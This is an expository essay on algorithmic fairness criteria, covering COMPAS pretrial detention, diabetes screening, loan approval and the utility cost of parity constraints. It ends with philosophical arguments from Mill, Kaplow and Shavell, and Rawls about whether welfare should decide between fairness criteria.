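| Requirement | Detained in A | Detained in B | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 200 | 70 |
| Predictive parity | 500 | 200 | 70 |
| Equal false negative rates | 315 | 200 | 52 |
| Demographic parity | 200 | 200 | 40 |
| Predictive equality | 159 | 200 | 36 |
| Error-rate parity | 500 | 441 | 20 |

Predictive parity does not reduce utility here because the single cutoff already satisfies it. This is a coincidence of the example, in which everyone detained under that cutoff has the same risk. Under error-rate parity, the court detains 248 people in B with a risk of only 0.3 and releases 7 of B's 200 people with a risk of 0.6. It prevents 490 crimes, compared with 420 under the single cutoff, but detains 941 people. The best rule for B under this constraint is not a threshold rule, which is consistent with the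 theorem because the theorem does not cover constraints on both error rates together.

These results depend on the relative sizes of the groups. If A had twice as many members with the same mix of risks, lowering its false positive rate would lose more utility than raising B's. Under predictive equality, the court would then detain all high-risk people in both groups and another 244 people in B with a risk of 0.3. So the same criterion would release hundreds of people in the original example and jail hundreds of extra people in this one.

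Predictive equality loses 34 units by the court's own measure. The 341 people in A whom the court no longer detains are better off, and a member of A who would not reoffend faces a 10.8 percent chance of detention instead of 33.9 percent. The utility function already counts this benefit, at half a crime per person. Someone who thinks the benefit is worth more should argue for a higher c, which would also apply to B.

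### Inframarginality

The single cutoff treats people with the same risk alike but still produces unequal error rates. Economists explain this through inframarginality. The treatment of people at the margin, close to the cutoff, reveals the standard a decision maker applies. An error rate averages over everyone in a category, including people far from the cutoff, so it also depends on how many such people each group contains.

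Suppose the police in the invented population arrested another 1,000 members of A who posed no risk, and the court released all of them. These arrests alone would lower A's false positive rate from 33.9 to 12.6 percent, close to B's. The court would still be applying the same cutoff and detaining the same people as before.

The concept comes from research on discrimination by human decision makers. Researchers cannot see the cutoff a person applies, so they have to infer it from statistics about the decisions. An average can mislead them, because two groups held to the same cutoff can have different averages. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that nobody needs to infer an algorithm's cutoffs, because they can be inspected directly. This holds only if the inspector also has reason to trust the scores.

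In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and colleagues illustrate the problem with survey data on about 15,000 American adults. They estimated each person's risk of diabetes from age, body mass index and race. About 11 percent of the Asian Americans and 9 percent of the white Americans have diabetes. A recommended screening cutoff of 1.5 percent risk would screen 81 percent of the Asian Americans and 69 percent of the white Americans. Among people without diabetes, the shares are 79 and 67 percent, so the rule violates both demographic parity and predictive equality. Raising the cutoff to 2.2 percent for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1 percent for white Americans would screen 75 percent of each group. But some Asian Americans would then miss a test that is worthwhile for them, and some white Americans would be tested when it isn't worthwhile for them.

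This case is particularly favourable to the single cutoff because each patient bears the burdens of the test and receives its benefits. The best decision for each person is therefore also the best for the population, and moving the cutoffs makes some members of both groups worse off with no gain to anyone else. In pretrial detention, the defendant bears much of the burden while other people receive most of the benefit, so a change that lowers total utility can still help people the court would otherwise have detained.

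### Equal base rates and "almost every" population

The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues does not apply when base rates are equal, but a single cutoff can still produce unequal error rates. For example, a third group in the invented population, C, could have 350 people at a risk of 0.1, 550 at 0.3 and 100 at 0.6. Its base rate would be 26 percent, the same as B's. At a cutoff of 0.5, the court would detain 100 people in C and 200 in B. The false positive rate would be 5.4 percent in C and 10.8 percent in B, because B has more people at both the high and low ends of the risk range. Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017) make the same point with two simulated populations that have equal average risk but differ in how many people are at high risk.

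One cutoff can maximize utility and also satisfy parity only if the groups' risk distributions happen to line up, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that this almost never happens. Specifically, if the best cutoff t lies strictly between 0 and 1, then for almost every collection of group-specific risk distributions with densities on [0, 1], no utility-maximizing rule satisfies demographic parity or predictive equality. Error-rate parity fails too, since it includes predictive equality.

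Here, a statement holds for "almost every" population if the exceptions take up no volume in the space of possible populations, as a line takes up no area in a square. If there were only m possible combinations of features and outcomes, each population would be a list of m shares that add up to 1, and the space of all such lists would be a shape with m − 1 dimensions. The proof extends this idea to continuous distributions. Intuitively, once t is fixed, demographic parity requires the share of A above t to equal the share of B above t. Even if the two shares are equal, a tiny change in either distribution can make them differ.

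The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because it is about exact equality. Two towns almost never have exactly the same average height, but the difference may be too small to matter. If parity allows a gap of a few percentage points, the set of populations in which a single cutoff satisfies it no longer has zero volume. Corbett-Davies and colleagues write that the spirit of their critique also applies to approximate parity, but this theorem does not show that. It shows that requiring exact parity nearly always lowers utility. The size of the loss depends on the population and has to be measured.

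Courts can also reduce the disparities without using separate cutoffs. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest collecting better data, which lowers error rates, or raising the cutoff for everyone, which reduces the number of people wrongly detained in every group. They also suggest replacing jail with an alternative such as community supervision, so that each mistake does less harm.

### The same cutoff on a misleading score

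In the derivation, p is the risk given the features X that the decision maker uses. Different features give different risks, which can be just as well calibrated, and the same cutoff then flags different people. Applying one cutoff to everyone's score therefore does not guarantee that everyone faces the same standard.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a malicious official who exploits this to release every white defendant. Suppose that 20 percent of Black defendants and 20 percent of white defendants would reoffend. The official announces that the court will detain anyone whose risk is above 30 percent. For Black defendants, the algorithm uses prior arrests and other information to assign risks of 10, 20 or 40 percent. For white defendants, it ignores this information and assigns everyone a risk of 20 percent. The scores are calibrated, since people with a score of 20 percent reoffend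 20 percent of the time in both groups. But the court detains the Black defendants with a score of 40 percent and releases all the white defendants, including the dangerous ones.

The official could hide the manipulation better by adding random noise to the favoured group's true risks and fitting a new model to the noisy values. The new predictions are calibrated but cluster around the group's average, below the cutoff. An auditor with only the scores and outcomes cannot tell whether the information about that group was poor to begin with or someone degraded it. To find out, the auditor needs access to the data and the model.

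Redlining, the practice of denying loans on the basis of neighbourhood, also involves ignoring information about a group, but to harm the group rather than to help it as the official does. In the first version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) describe a bank that wants to turn away minority applicants, so it scores people only by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. If majority and minority applicants in the same neighbourhood default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank rejects creditworthy people who live in high-risk areas.

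Discarding information this way also lowers total utility, which would fall from 70 to 50 units in the invented population if every member of B received the group's average risk as a score. Maximizing utility rules out the manipulation, but only if the decision maker has to use the best available estimates. An outsider can check whether the estimates are the best available by trying to build a better model. When Corbett-Davies and colleagues trained their own on the Broward data, it ranked defendants slightly more accurately than COMPAS. Given a random defendant who reoffended violently and a random one who did not, their model scored the reoffender higher 75 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for COMPAS. They found no evidence that any organization had left out information on purpose, but negligence can have the same effect.

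The best available risk estimates may need to include group membership. At the same age and body mass index, Asian Americans have diabetes more often than white Americans, so a model that leaves out race underestimates the risk for Asian patients and overestimates it for white patients. Corbett-Davies and colleagues calculate that a 1.5 percent cutoff on the race-blind score amounts to a cutoff of about 3 percent for Asian patients and 1 percent for white patients. COMPAS has a similar problem with sex. In Broward County, about 55 percent of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with about 65 percent of men with the same score. Women with a 7 were about as likely to reoffend as men with a 5.

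Corbett-Davies and colleagues also prove that if group membership adds enough predictive information, no rule that ignores it can maximize utility. Applying one threshold to everyone is therefore different from ignoring race and sex, and the two can conflict. The conflict is not always serious, since adding race to the model for Broward County did not improve its accuracy. They also accept that blind scores can have legal, political and social benefits that outweigh the lost utility. Race-specific scores in medicine, for example, might encourage false beliefs about inherent differences between races.

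### Constraints that favour people below a cutoff

The theorem about separate cutoffs does not cover predictive parity. In *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022) derived the best rule under predictive parity and found that it can require selecting people *below* a cutoff in one group and rejecting those above it.

A bank decides which loans to approve using p, the probability that an applicant repays. Predictive parity requires approved applicants in both groups to have the same repayment rate, v. Fixing v also fixes the average profit per loan, so if that profit is positive, the bank wants to approve as many people as it can in each group while keeping the average p of those approved at v. If v is above the group's base rate, the bank starts with the highest p and works downwards until the average falls to v. If v is below the base rate,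 approving everyone would make the average too high, so the bank has to reject some applicants. Rejecting those with the highest p lowers the average fastest, which lets the bank approve the most people.

In one of their simulations, the bank earns 7 on a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default, so its unconstrained cutoff is a repayment probability of 0.3. The smaller group is a tenth of the size of the larger one, and 60 percent of its members would repay, compared with 39 percent of the larger group. Under predictive parity, the most profitable rule approves people in the larger group whose repayment probability is at least 0.37 and people in the smaller group whose probability is *at most* 0.84. In both groups, 56 percent of those approved then repay. The bank turns away the best applicants in the smaller group because changing its decisions about the larger group would cost more. When the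 groups are the same size, the best rule sets a minimum probability for each, but the minimum is much higher for the group with the lower base rate (0.44, compared with 0.08 for the other group).

Baumann and colleagues also fitted a risk model to ProPublica's data. In one version, missing a reoffender is treated as 5.5 times as bad as a wrongful detention, each measured against the correct decision, so without a fairness constraint the court detains defendants whose risk is above 0.15. Predictive parity changes this cutoff to 0.27 for white defendants and 0.05 for everyone else, so the court detains almost all non-white defendants. If the non-white group had been much smaller, the best rule under predictive parity would have released its riskiest members. Imposing predictive parity to protect a disadvantaged group could therefore make its members considerably worse off.

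A stronger criterion, sufficiency, also requires that the people who are *not* selected have the outcome at the same rate in both groups. Under the assumptions of Baumann and colleagues, the best rule that satisfies sufficiency, if one exists, must select some people over others in the same group who have a higher probability of the outcome, in every group except one. For example, the bank might hold a lottery among all applicants above a cutoff, because approving all of them would give the wrong repayment rate among those it rejects.

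Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, study a wider range of fairness measures, including partial fairness and measures of how much people gain or lose from a decision. They look for Pareto-optimal rules, which no alternative can beat on utility or fairness without doing worse on the other. They prove that every such rule has a cutoff in each group, but may select the people above it or the people below it. If fairness concerns average benefit and selection helps everyone, or harms everyone, the optimal rules always select the people above the cutoff. Selecting the people below it can be optimal when selection helps people at some probabilities and harms them at others.

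One example is a medical treatment with severe side effects. A patient gains 1 from it if ill and loses 1 if healthy, so treatment benefits the patient on average when the probability of illness is above 0.5. The decision maker gains 1 from treating an ill patient but loses only 0.5 from treating a healthy one, so the best cutoff for the decision maker is a third. Fairness here means a small gap between the two groups' average benefits. As the permitted gap shrinks, the best rule lowers the cutoff for the better-off group until it treats every member, including those with a negative expected benefit. To reduce that group's average further, it stops treating the patients most likely to be ill, because this loses the decision maker the least utility per unit of benefit removed. The loss is 1 unit for a patient certain to be ill and 1.375 units for one with a 70 percent probability of illness.

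These results describe what a decision maker would do if it maximized its own utility subject to one numerical constraint. A regulator could forbid reversed cutoffs, which would reduce utility further. Wilms and Heitz's theorem also covers only one fairness score at a time, so it does not apply to error-rate parity or sufficiency.

An algorithm trained to reduce disparities can apply different cutoffs to different groups even when group membership is removed from its data. Wilms and Heitz examined an existing learning algorithm that predicts, without access to group membership, whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. It balances accuracy against the gap between two groups in how often it predicts a high income. When they reconstructed its decisions at a gap of 5 percentage points, they found that it applied a lower cutoff to one group than to the other, although both cutoffs were blurred.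 Other features were evidently enough for it to roughly distinguish the groups.

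## How much utility fairness constraints have cost in measured cases

A fairness constraint cannot raise the utility that a court or clinic is trying to maximize, but the theorems do not show how much the constraint lowers it. In 2017, Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the loss for Broward County as an increase in violent crime.

### Broward County

The sample consisted of 3,377 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's records who had received a COMPAS score within 30 days of an arrest for something other than an ordinary traffic offence. It included only those who were arrested for a violent crime within two years of the score or who spent two years outside custody without such an arrest. The label was a violent arrest within two years, which is narrower than ProPublica's label of any new arrest.

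The researchers trained a logistic regression on all the available information except race. They assumed the court would detain 30 percent of defendants, the share COMPAS rated medium or high risk. For each fairness criterion, they looked for the cutoffs that satisfied it, kept detention at 30 percent and prevented as much violent crime as possible. They repeated this on 100 random splits of the data, using 70 percent of the defendants to train the model and choose the cutoffs, and the rest to measure the results. The table gives the averages.

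| Requirement | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees who are low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 9% | 17% |
| Predictive equality | 7% | 14% |
| Conditional demographic parity | 4% | 10% |

The baseline is a single cutoff that also detains 30 percent. "Low-risk" defendants are those the court would release under that cutoff. Because the number of detainees is fixed, each low-risk detainee takes the place of someone riskier.

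For conditional demographic parity, the researchers matched defendants on prior convictions, grouped as none, 1–2, 3–4, and 5 or more. The utility lost under this criterion depends heavily on the choice of factor. If the court treated every feature in the data as a legitimate reason for detention, the criterion would impose no constraint and no utility would be lost.

The single cutoff also has a drawback. In the same study, it detained 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Among those with no later violent arrest, it detained 32 percent of Black and 14 percent of white defendants.

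Of every 1,000 defendants, the court detains 300, and demographic parity replaces 17 percent of these, or 51. To equalize the detention rates without changing the total, the court has to detain more white defendants and fewer Black ones, so the 51 newly detained people are white and the 51 newly released people are Black. If 10 percent of the 700 people released under the single cutoff would commit a violent crime, a 9 percent increase would raise the number from 70 to about 76, or one more violent crime for every eight people exchanged. The estimate can't be used to decide whether detaining 51 fewer Black defendants and 51 more white ones is worth that increase.

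The estimate also depends on how the researchers set up the problem. They gave every violent crime the same weight and every detention the same weight. They measured crime by arrests, so errors in who gets arrested carry over into the results. The sample includes people arrested for violence during the two years but leaves out people without such an arrest who were not free for the whole period, so it probably overstates how common violent crime is. The researchers also fixed the detention rate at 30 percent, so the whole loss appears as crime. A court that could change that rate would lose no more utility, since it could keep the rate at 30 percent.

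### What makes a loss large or small

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, derived a formula for the loss. Let p be a person's risk and c the best single cutoff. If the constrained rule involves no lottery, the utility lost per person is

E[ |p − c| × 1(the constraint changes the decision) ],

where the second factor is 1 for people whose decision changes and 0 for everyone else. A constraint is therefore expensive if it changes many decisions, or if it changes decisions about people whose risk is far from the cutoff.

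The formula gives the same answer for the invented population if it is applied to the people whose decisions change, including those chosen by lottery. Demographic parity loses 30 units because it releases 300 people in A whose risk of 0.6 is 0.1 above the cutoff. Error-rate parity loses about 50 units, nearly all from detaining 248 people in B whose risk is 0.2 below the cutoff.

In most real populations, some people are very close to the cutoff c, and changing the decisions about them reduces utility very little. Suppose that people are spread evenly over the risks near c. If the court moves one group's cutoff by δ, the number of decisions that change is proportional to δ. The people affected are on average δ/2 from c, so the total loss is proportional to δ², and halving the shift cuts the loss to a quarter.

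Allowing some gap between groups can avoid much of the loss in utility. In Broward County, the single cutoff leaves a gap of 22 percentage points in detention rates. If risks there were spread evenly, a rule that allowed a gap of 11 points would raise violent crime by roughly 2 percent, compared with 9 percent for a rule that allowed no gap. Menon and Williamson prove more generally that, when unfairness is measured as a difference between rates, the loss is a convex function of the fairness required. Each further step of the same size towards parity therefore reduces utility by at least as much as the one before. The loss is zero when the single cutoff already satisfies the constraint. The proof of convexity does not cover constraints on the ratio between two rates.

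The size of the gap left by the single cutoff depends on what Menon and Williamson call the alignment between the outcome and group membership. If the features that predict the outcome also predict group membership, the people above the cutoff will come disproportionately from one group. Prior arrests have this effect in Broward County, where they strongly predict reoffending and are more common among Black defendants. If the features only weakly predict group membership, the single cutoff comes close to demographic parity by itself.

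The utility lost to a fairness constraint also depends on the cutoff, even when the groups have very different risks. In the invented population, a cutoff of 0.05 would put everyone in jail. Detention rates and error rates would then be the same for each group, so requiring them to be equal would not reduce utility.

### Equal screening for diabetes

The loss can be small, as in the diabetes example that Corbett-Davies and colleagues published in 2023. To equalize screening rates, the single cutoff of 1.5 percent risk is replaced with cutoffs of about 2.2 percent for Asian Americans and 1 percent for white Americans. This changes the decision for only about 6 percent of each group, and the people affected all have risks fairly close to 1.5 percent.

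A screening cutoff of 1.5 percent risk implies that finding a case of diabetes is worth about 67 times the burden of a test. An Asian American with a risk of 2.2 percent who misses screening loses 0.022 × 67 − 1, or about 0.47 times the burden of a test. A white American with a risk of 1 percent who gets an unnecessary test loses about 0.33 times that burden. Everyone else affected loses less. Averaged over the whole group, the loss is at most 0.028 times the burden of a test for Asian Americans and 0.020 times for white Americans.

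*Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) puts the total burden of a test at roughly $100, including time off work. At that price, equal screening would cost at most about $2.80 per Asian American adult and $2 per white American adult.

Some individual losses are serious even though the average loss is small. About one in every 1,000 Asian American adults would have diabetes and miss the test that could have found it. The small average loss is also a weak argument for equal screening here, because equal screening benefits nobody. It does show that an example can demonstrate a conflict between parity and utility even when the conflict is small.

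### Programmes that can help only a few people

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four cases involving programmes that help people rather than punish them. Three came from work with government agencies. The fourth was an exercise using public data from DonorsChoose, a website where US teachers ask for donations to their classrooms.

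| Programme | Capacity | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail, Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people in four months | White and non-white people |
| Housing safety inspections, San Jose, California | Too few staff to inspect all 4,500 properties each year | Higher- and lower-income neighbourhoods |
| Support for students at risk of dropping out, San Salvador | 10,000 of about 300,000 students | Students well above the usual age for their grade, and others |
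| Help for classroom requests at risk of going unfunded | 1,000 requests in two months | Schools with more and less poverty |

Their fairness criterion was equal recall across groups. Recall is the share of people in need whom the programme reaches, or one minus the false negative rate. They kept the number of places fixed and gave each group its own cutoff. To test whether the adjustment would work in practice, they chose the cutoffs on one period's data and applied them to a later period. They measured performance by precision, or PPV, which is the share of selected people who had the outcome.

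Without separate cutoffs for each group, recall was 50 percent higher for white people in Johnson County, and the disparity among students in San Salvador reached 250 percent. The group cutoffs greatly reduced these disparities, and precision changed by no more than 1 percentage point in any of the four cases. In a first experiment with many models for Johnson County, precision fell by an average of 0.06 points. A more elaborate method, which picked the best model for each group separately, did no better.

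Rodolfa and colleagues conclude that the trade-off was negligible in practice. They found no statistically significant difference in precision, but they compared only a limited number of time periods, so their tests cannot rule out a small loss. Even a small loss may matter in a large programme. With 10,000 places, a drop in precision of one percentage point would give 100 more places to students who would have stayed in school anyway.

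The contrast with Broward County also comes partly from the units used. In the calculation above, demographic parity led to about 6 more violent crimes per 1,000 defendants. Since the court detained 300 people, a 9% increase in violent crime can also be described as a 2-point fall in precision. The Broward loss is still larger than those in the four programmes, but the gap is smaller than the two papers' conclusions suggest.

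Rodolfa and colleagues offer two possible explanations for their results, one of which is scarcity. If a programme has few places, its cutoff is high, and people just above and just below it are all quite likely to need help, so exchanging some of them for others changes little. Suppose two groups have the same number of people in need and similar precision, but recall is 50 percent higher in one. Equalizing recall would move about a tenth of the places. If precision fell by less than 1 point, the people exchanged must have differed in their probability of needing help by less than 10 points on average. A difference that small fits both the scarcity explanation and Menon and Williamson's formula.

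When Rodolfa and colleagues varied the number of places in Johnson County, precision stayed essentially the same with and without the adjustment at every size they tried. Over that range, their results don't confirm the larger losses that the same reasoning predicts for programmes with more places.

Their other explanation concerns how well the model predicts in each group. If it predicts much less well for one group, the programme may have to go far down that group's list, selecting many people who don't need help, to reach enough who do. In the four models, this difference between groups was apparently too small to matter.

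The loss implied by the theorem about single cutoffs can also vanish in measurements because the theorem assumes that the decision maker knows the true risks given the available features. A trained model only estimates those risks, and its errors may differ between groups. Separate cutoffs can then correct some of the errors while equalizing recall, so performance on new data may not fall. The theorem still holds, but it cannot be used to predict the loss from an actual model.

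### Leaving race out of medical risk scores

Another constraint restricts a model's inputs instead of its error rates. Many hospitals and researchers want risk scores that do not use race. Manski (2021), in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, objects that leaving race out lowers patients' well-being whenever it changes the best clinical decision. The size of the harm depends on how often the decision changes and how much is at stake.

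Coots and colleagues studied diabetes risk prediction using national survey data on about 18,000 adults from 2011 to 2018. They compared a model based on age and body mass index with one that also used race and ethnicity. The simpler model made substantial errors. Among Asian Americans to whom it assigned a 1 percent risk, about 2 percent had diabetes. Adding family history, income and other features did not eliminate these errors.

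They then valued a detected case at 70 times the burden of a test and calculated how much better off people would be under the model that included race. The results below assume a test burden of $100.

| Group | Same screening decision under both models | Average gain per person from including race |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 84% | $7.70 |
| White | 93% | $1.60 |
| Hispanic | 96% | $0.05 |
| Black | 97% | $0.04 |

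Over the whole population, the gain averaged about $1.50 per person. Even among Asian Americans whose screening decision changed, it averaged about $48, or half the burden of a test. As in Menon and Williamson's formula, the gain is small because a better model changes everyone's estimated risk but changes decisions only for people near the cutoff, who have little to gain or lose from screening.

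The dollar figures depend on a rough guess about the burden of a test, and on the assumption that finding diabetes is worth the same at any age and in every group. Changing the assumed value of detection made relatively little difference. Coots and colleagues conclude that the clinical benefits of including race may not justify doing so where there are important reasons to leave it out, such as the risk of losing patients' trust. According to *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), nobody knows how much accuracy patients would give up to reduce the racial disparities that concern medical commentators.

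Including race in the model may matter more when tests are scarce. Coots and colleagues consider a budget that covers only the riskiest half of Americans, which would raise the cutoff to about 6 percent even though people with a risk of 1.5 percent would still benefit from a test. The gain to racial minorities from including race would then be about ten times as large. A person with a 6 percent risk gains 0.06 × 70 − 1 = 3.2 times the burden of a test from being screened, so someone the model wrongly places just below the cutoff loses about $320, compared with almost nothing at a cutoff of 1.5 percent. The population as a whole gains less than this suggests because the number of tests is fixed, so giving one person a test means another goes without.

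*A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. The benefit of including race in risk predictions was again smaller than expected, partly because most people received the same decision either way. HealthDay reported this in *Small Clinical Benefit Seen for Race-Aware Over Unaware Risk Predictions* (2024), when the study appeared online. The study used a simple utility function and assumed that the models with race were accurate. It also found that the benefit may be larger when scores determine who gets scarce care.

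Other medical studies report accuracy without converting it into utility, which makes them harder to compare. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction* reports that a model with race and ethnicity ranked a woman who developed advanced breast cancer above one who did not 68.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.7 percent for a model without those variables. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* reports a larger difference, with the omission of race lowering the estimated risk of a typical Black patient by about 3 percentage points. In that cohort, 35.9 percent of Black patients and 20.7 percent of white patients had a cardiovascular event within three years. A 3-point error could matter a great deal to patients near a treatment cutoff but not to those far above it.

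Leaving out race did change many decisions in lung cancer screening. *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models* examined a model that selects people for screening by the years of life they are likely to gain. Without race and ethnicity, the model's risk estimates became inaccurate and substantially fewer African Americans qualified. The researchers also tested a "counterfactual" method of setting eligibility, which made more African Americans eligible without taking eligibility away from anyone.

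## The argument that welfare should decide between fairness criteria

A court that learns that demographic parity would raise violent crime by 9 percent could still decide to accept the increase. Anyone who rejects the constraint because of that loss needs a moral argument as well as an estimate. The argument has four premises:

1. Where fairness criteria conflict, the right rule is the one with the best expected consequences for people's welfare.
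2. The recorded outcome, such as a new arrest, is the outcome that matters.
3. The utility function counts the right people and gives them the right weights.
4. Effects outside the single decision make no important difference.

Premises 2 to 4 imply that the decision maker's utility function measures welfare. A single threshold maximizes that function, so by premise 1 it is the right rule. Parity constraints that force a different rule lower welfare, so on this argument they should be rejected.

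Premise 2 is covered in the section on what the predicted outcome measures. Premise 3, including whether some groups should have extra weight, is covered in the section on whose costs and benefits the utility function counts. Premise 4 comes up in the discussions of scarce places, effects on others and long-run effects.

Premise 1 is an ethical claim, and the conclusion follows only from a strict version of it, in which parity has no value for its own sake. If a court ranks rules by their welfare minus λ times the gap in detention rates between two groups, where λ is the weight it gives to parity for its own sake, Premise 1 sets λ to zero. When risks vary smoothly near the cutoff, a small shift in one group's cutoff toward parity narrows the gap in proportion to the shift, while the welfare lost grows with the square of the shift. A court with any positive λ will therefore move at least slightly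 away from the single threshold.

### Mill on conflicting maxims of justice

The classical defence of premise 1 is in chapter 5 of John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1863). Mill was answering people who thought that utility was too uncertain a standard, since everyone interprets it differently, and that the demands of justice were plain. He replied that people disagree about justice just as much, and that even a single person believes in several maxims of justice that sometimes conflict.

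Mill's first example is punishment. Some people think it is just to punish someone only for that person's own good. Others think that punishing adults for their own good is despotic, and that the only just aim is to protect other people. The social reformer Robert Owen thought all punishment unjust, because criminals did not form their own characters. Each view rests on a principle most people accept: that it is wrong to sacrifice one person for others without consent, that people have a right to defend themselves, and that it is wrong to punish people for what they cannot help. According to Mill, each side can defend its view only until it has to answer the principles behind the other two.

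He then asked whether the more talented workers in a cooperative should earn more. Some argue that people who do their best deserve equal pay and that talent already brings enough advantages, while others argue that talented workers produce more and have a claim to what they produce. Mill observed that one side considers what the individual should receive and the other what the community should give. He thought any choice between them on grounds of justice would be arbitrary, and concluded that "social utility alone can decide the preference." He treated taxation the same way. Some people defend taxing everyone in proportion to their means, and others defend taking a higher percentage from those with more to spare. Mill thought there was even a case in justice for charging everyone the same sum, as a club does.

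The wage dispute resembles the one over COMPAS, in which ProPublica looked at errors from the defendant's side and Northpointe from the court's. The impossibility theorems also strengthen Mill's case in one respect. Calibration and balanced scores cannot both hold when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, whereas someone could hope that Mill's maxims would prove compatible once philosophers had stated them carefully enough.

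But a conflict between two principles does not show that utility has to settle it. One principle may matter more, or one may not be a requirement of justice. The philosophers Brian Hedden and Deborah Hellman have debated whether justice requires equal error rates. Mill's reply to his opponents also works against him, because if people disagree about utility as much as about justice, utility is no better at settling disputes. For example, estimates of the relative harm of a false negative vary widely. Some writers reverse Mill's order and use fairness criteria to choose between competing utility functions.

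Mill's argument better supports the weaker claim that consequences must count for something. A false positive does far more harm in a bail hearing than in a medical screening, and it would be strange to ignore that difference when choosing between fairness criteria. But a court can consider the difference in harm and still give parity some independent weight.

### Principles that can make everyone worse off

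Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, argue that fairness principles should have no independent weight. A method of judging policies is welfarist if it considers only how well off each individual would be. They proved that any method that also gives weight to something else will sometimes violate the Pareto principle, which holds that one policy is better than another if everyone prefers it.

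The proof uses a function F that gives every possible state of the world a number, with higher numbers for better states. If F depends on something besides individual welfare, there are two states, x and y, such that each person is equally well off in both but F(x) is higher than F(y). Let z be the same as y except that everyone has a little more of some good they all want. Everyone prefers z to y, and therefore to x. But if F varies continuously with the amount of that good, a small enough increase leaves F(z) below F(x). F then ranks x above z even though everyone prefers z.

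Error-rate parity can lead to the same result. In the invented population, the best rule under predictive equality releases 341 people in A whom the single threshold would detain. Detaining them would prevent 205 crimes at a cost of 0.5 units per detainee, or about 171 units in total. Suppose the detainees bear all of this cost, and the people whom detention makes safer compensate them with 171 units. The detainees are then no worse off than if the court had released them, and 34 units remain to share among everybody. A court that still required equal false positive rates would be choosing an outcome that everyone likes less.

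This is a good argument against valuing equal error rates for their own sake. It is weaker against someone who objects to the harm that unequal errors do, because the compensation in the example makes up for that harm. Courts do not normally arrange such payments. Without them, the 341 people are better off under predictive equality, and the Pareto principle does not favour either rule.

The theorem also depends on continuity. A court that compared policies by welfare and used error-rate parity only to break ties would give some role to a principle other than welfare without ever choosing against everyone's wishes. Continuity excludes this method because the slightest gain in welfare would outweigh any amount of unfairness.

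Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) raised a different objection. They accepted the theorem for a single society with one set of individual preferences. But in social choice theory, welfarism usually also requires applying the same method whatever people's preferences are, and they argued that extending the theorem that far takes further assumptions. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agreed in their reply but considered the point irrelevant to their purpose. The principles they had in mind, such as rewarding merit or making the punishment fit the crime, use information other than welfare within a single society, and the theorem covers that case.

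Someone can fully accept the theorem without having to maximize total welfare. A method that gives extra weight to gains for the worst-off is also welfarist and satisfies the Pareto principle. It might favour a rule other than the single threshold if one group of defendants is much worse off than another.

Some research on algorithms reaches similar conclusions. In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen (2019) treated training a classifier as maximizing social welfare, with implied weights on individuals and groups. They found that tightening a parity constraint can make both groups worse off, so always preferring the "more fair" classifier violates the Pareto principle. *Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) also reports that fairness constraints can harm both advantaged and disadvantaged people, but it looks for fair policies among those that are not Pareto dominated. Fairness can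 then help decide between policies when each would be better for some people and worse for others, as in most disputes about bail.

### Gains to some people and losses to others

Premise 1 allows a large enough gain for some people to make up for a loss to others. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls objected that utilitarianism fails to take the separateness of persons seriously. A person can sensibly accept pain now for a greater benefit later, because the same person receives the benefit. Utilitarians apply this reasoning to society as a whole, even though the people who lose may never share in the gain.

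The objection has little force against using a single threshold for diabetes screening, where the patient who bears the burden of the test may also benefit from it. It is much stronger for pretrial detention. Under the single threshold, the court in the invented population detains 280 people who would not have reoffended. They lose their liberty so that others will be safer, and the total of 70 units does not show how that burden is distributed.

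However, this is an objection to detaining people on the basis of risk, and it does not consistently support parity. The best rule under error-rate parity detains 451 people who would not have reoffended, many more than the single threshold does. Under predictive equality the number falls to about 144, but only because of the sizes of the two groups. Someone worried about sacrificing defendants for the public could ask for a higher cutoff for everybody.

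Rawls asked what principles people would choose if they did not know what position they would have in society. The economist John Harsanyi had already used a similar idea to defend utilitarianism, arguing that someone with an equal chance of being anyone would want the highest average utility. With the court's weights, that person would choose the single threshold even though the false positives fell mainly on A. Rawls thought people in this position would refuse that gamble and protect their basic liberties first. They might well reject detention for predicted crimes at any cutoff.

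Other critics of utilitarianism appeal to rights. Robert Nozick described rights as side constraints, or limits on what anyone may do to a person even when crossing them would increase total welfare. One example would be a right not to be jailed without proof of guilt. Such rights protect individuals, whereas parity criteria constrain group averages and can leave people with the same risk unequally protected. The best rule for predictive equality gives the two groups equal false positive rates, but someone with a risk of 0.6 who would not reoffend has a 32 percent chance of being detained in A and is certain to be detained in B.

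Consequentialists, who judge actions only by their outcomes, can reply that rights rest on utility. For Mill, to have a right is to have something that society ought to defend, and it ought to do so because of general utility. The most important rights protect security, which people need to enjoy almost anything else. He thought this was why rights seem absolute, and he considered justice the most binding part of morality.

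Rule consequentialists give a related answer. They look for the set of rules with the best overall results instead of judging each action separately. A court that regularly jailed people for crimes they had not committed might make everyone feel insecure, even if each detention seemed worthwhile by itself. The best set of rules might therefore include strict limits on detention.

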